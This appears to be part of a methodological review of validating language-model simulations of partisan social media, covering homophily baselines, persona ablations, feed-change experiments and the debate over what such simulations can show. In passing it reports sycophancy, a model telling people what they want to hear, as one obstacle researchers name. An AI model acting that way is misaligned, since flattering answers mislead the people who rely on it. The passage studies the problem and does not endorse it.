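| Quantity | Real users | Rule with *h* = 3.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows among legislators, E-I | −0.57 | −0.57 (fitted) |
| Mentions among legislators, E-I | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| Retweets among legislators, E-I | −0.81 | −0.57 |
| Effect of a shared party on the odds of a follow, same state | About 4 times | About 4 times |
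| The same, different states | About 10 times | About 4 times |
| Blocking an opponent, compared with a neutral account | About 4 times as often | No prediction |
| Average rating of the other party, from 0 to 100 | Mid-twenties | No prediction |

The rule does well on mentions and on follows within a state, but it fails on retweets and on follows between states, and it makes no prediction about hostility. To justify its extra complexity, a simulation with language models should do better on at least some of these rows without refitting. Larooij and Törnberg's platform can't be tested on all of them because its agents can't mention or block anyone.

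### Remove persona layers and change the wording

Michailidis and colleagues end their paper with an eight-point checklist. Researchers should publish the exact persona text and the rules that produced it, distinguish what an agent knows about itself from what others can see, and state which attributes they intend as instructions. They should remove parts of the persona, reword it, try several models, and vary the part of the simulation their claim is about. Finally, they should compare the results with several human findings and report mismatches as well as matches.

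The checklist includes measuring the effect of removing each part alone as well as the cumulative effect, but the same paper's main results come from cumulative removal. The persona has three layers, each present or absent, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. Running all eight would show whether the party sentence hides an effect of the love and hate lists.

Li and Tao also recommend negative controls, changes that ought to make no difference. The team could swap the order of two facts about an agent's job and hobbies. If this moves the index by 0.05, a similar shift after a change to the feed is weak evidence that the feed had an effect. Another control needs no new run, because the team can randomly shuffle the party labels in existing results and recalculate the index. It should come out near 0 if the parties are equally large, and any other value points to an error in the analysis.

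Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the design, such as a different network, from changes to how the same design is presented to the model, such as bullet points instead of prose. They ask researchers to register the planned changes beforehand and state what would count as preserving the claim. Dependence on a real social condition only narrows the claim, but dependence on formatting undermines it. The audit ends in one of four verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

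By these criteria, the near-total split among agents with full personas seems to depend on implementation choices. No fact about American voters requires turning a rating of 90 into a sentence about love while leaving out a rating of 89. Removing the party sentence is harder to classify because it also removes a true fact about the person.

Testing every combination of eight personas, four models and three wordings, with ten repetitions each, takes 960 runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 per run on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and $100 on a more capable one. At those prices, the full set would cost $4,800 or $96,000. (They put the cost of a similar set of 1,000 runs on the more capable model at half a million dollars, but their own price per run gives $100,000.) Changing one thing at a time takes only 13 versions, or 130 runs,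 but it can miss combinations, such as a wording that matters for only one model.

Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything. They advise starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, trying more than two variants of each, and using models from several companies before generalising about language-model agents.

### Check individuals and groups

Tonin and colleagues' comparison with survey respondents showed that a network can have the right total and still give individuals the wrong friends. Ye and colleagues point out a related problem with repeated runs: two runs may produce equally clear echo chambers even though many agents have moved from one cluster to another. A team that wants to explain why certain people end up in echo chambers should therefore check whether the same persona has similar neighbours from run to run.

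The team should compare the whole distribution of answers, not only the average, because ChatGPT's answers to the ANES questions had a realistic average but varied far too little between people. It should do this separately for Democrats, Republicans and any other group its claim mentions.

Small groups need oversampling. Among 500 agents drawn at random, a group that makes up 2% of voters has about ten members. Li and Tao warn that such a group may set off a cascade in a real population and that a few well-connected accounts can decide the outcome, so a small simulation may be unstable in ways that a large society isn't. Matching the share of each age group and each party separately doesn't solve this, because a sample can have the right number of young people and Republicans but far too many young Republicans.

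### Predict the effect of a new feed

Most simulated platforms are built to predict the effects of changing a platform, which is harder than matching an existing network. Two field experiments would make good targets for a simulation to reproduce. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 election to show Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, and concluded in 2023 that such sources are "prevalent but not polarizing". In 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published an experiment that used a browser extension to re-rank posts on X expressing partisan animosity, which did change people's feelings about the other party.

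The two experiments are a better test together than separately. A simulation in which nothing ever changes the agents' feelings would match only the Facebook result, and one in which every new feed changes them would match only the X result.

Agents with survey-based personas are likely to fail in the first way. If every prompt repeats that the agent hates the Republican Party, its feelings can change little after a week of milder posts. A correct prediction of no effect on Facebook would then come from the persona and would not be evidence about Facebook. The agents need feelings that can change, and the team needs to ask them the thermometer questions before and after the run.

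Both experiments are now public, so a recent model may have been trained on their results. The team should use a model with a training cutoff before publication, or an experiment with unreleased results.

Detecting small effects also takes many runs. Suppose a new feed shifts the E-I index by 0.03 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.06, as in the worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need 2 × (2.8 × 0.06 / 0.03)² ≈ 63 runs of each version, whereas Larooij and Törnberg ran five.

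Li and colleagues came close to this kind of test, but they studied attention to news, not partisanship. They created 15,000 agents, ran them on GPT-4o mini for 20 steps, and analysed the 13,835 that acted at least once. In some versions of the 40-post feed, they replaced two or four random posts with posts from reliable news outlets. In others, they moved two news posts to the top or displayed them under a celebrity's name.

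News attracted 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows in the unaltered feed, 7.6% with two added posts and 12.0% with four. The researchers compared the effect of the added posts with that of a field experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube to recommend more news to real people. To put the studies on one scale, the researchers divided the rise in news's share of attention by the rise in its share of the feed.

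| Version | Rise in share of feed | Rise in share of attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two added posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four added posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

Li and colleagues describe the agents' ratios as closely aligned with the human one, but they didn't compare them with a simple baseline. Somebody who reacted to posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would attract the same share of reactions as its share of the feed. The agents who saw four added posts had a ratio closer to 1 than to that of the people on YouTube. These agents are also the fairer comparison, because their increase in news was more similar to the increase on YouTube.

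The other versions have no human comparison. Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, raising the share of reactions that went to news to 40.8%, but Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of this effect literally. In the unaltered feed, 70% of the agents' reactions went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while a model may favour the first posts only because it receives all 40 as one long text.

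Even a perfect match would not have validated partisan agents, because these agents had only a name, age, gender and education level. The most useful idea for partisan simulations is Li and colleagues' suggestion that future work make the prediction before running the experiment on people, so that the model cannot have already read the result.

### What a pass would justify

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such tests. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) name five obstacles, including sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) and poor generalisation to new situations, and argue that all five can be addressed. They suggest remedies such as prompts with more context and fine-tuning on social science data. They think simulations are already good enough for exploratory research and for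 developing theories, and that wider use may soon be possible.

Larooij and Törnberg are more doubtful. A simple model such as Schelling's is useful because anyone can see why it produces segregation, and a model closely fitted to data is useful because it matches the world. They argue that simulations with language models currently offer neither advantage. They also see a role for these simulations in early theorising, however, so both sides accept exploratory claims but disagree about claims concerning mechanisms and policy.

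Li and Tao reject the view, which they attribute to Anthis and colleagues, that more human-like agents would be enough. They argue that results also depend on who sees what, who acts when and what everyone knows at the start, and they want researchers to write these rules out and log them. Critics worry that this would bring back the rigid rules of older models, with the language model adding little. Li and Tao reply that if researchers don't write the rules out, the rules are still there, hidden in prompts and software.

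In Zheng and colleagues' two-player example, matching each individual's choices was not enough to match the group, which supports Li and Tao in principle. The partisan simulations don't yet show whether the personas or the way agents are connected matters more in practice. Changing the personas had a much larger effect than changing the feed, but none of the teams has tried a different rule for whom agents can follow.

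*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Touzel et al., 2026) calls for the field to stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests. Touzel and colleagues worry that people will use untested simulators for high-stakes decisions. Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare, but once published they would end up in the training data of later models, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

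*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* notes that GPT-4's simulated results correlate strongly with human ones across hundreds of experimental comparisons, including some from after the model's training cutoff, but argues that this doesn't show that the simulation works as people do. The homophily rule is a small example of this, since it gives the right share of cross-party follows without explaining why people prefer their own party. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises the related habit of replicating some human results and then recommending the models for the whole subject.

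*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that replication shouldn't be the main goal, because the purpose of a simulation is to explain social patterns. That is a fair objection to studies that stop once they have reproduced an echo chamber. The test is still needed, because an explanation of partisan sorting is of little use if the simulation behind it gets the sorting wrong.

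A simulation that predicted the results of both the Facebook and the X experiments, and beat the simple baselines, would deserve some trust in predicting the effects of similar changes to what people see. It would support a claim about the mechanism only if the team had also varied the supposed cause. It would not justify a forecast about replacing follows with topic-based communities, because neither experiment changed how people connect.
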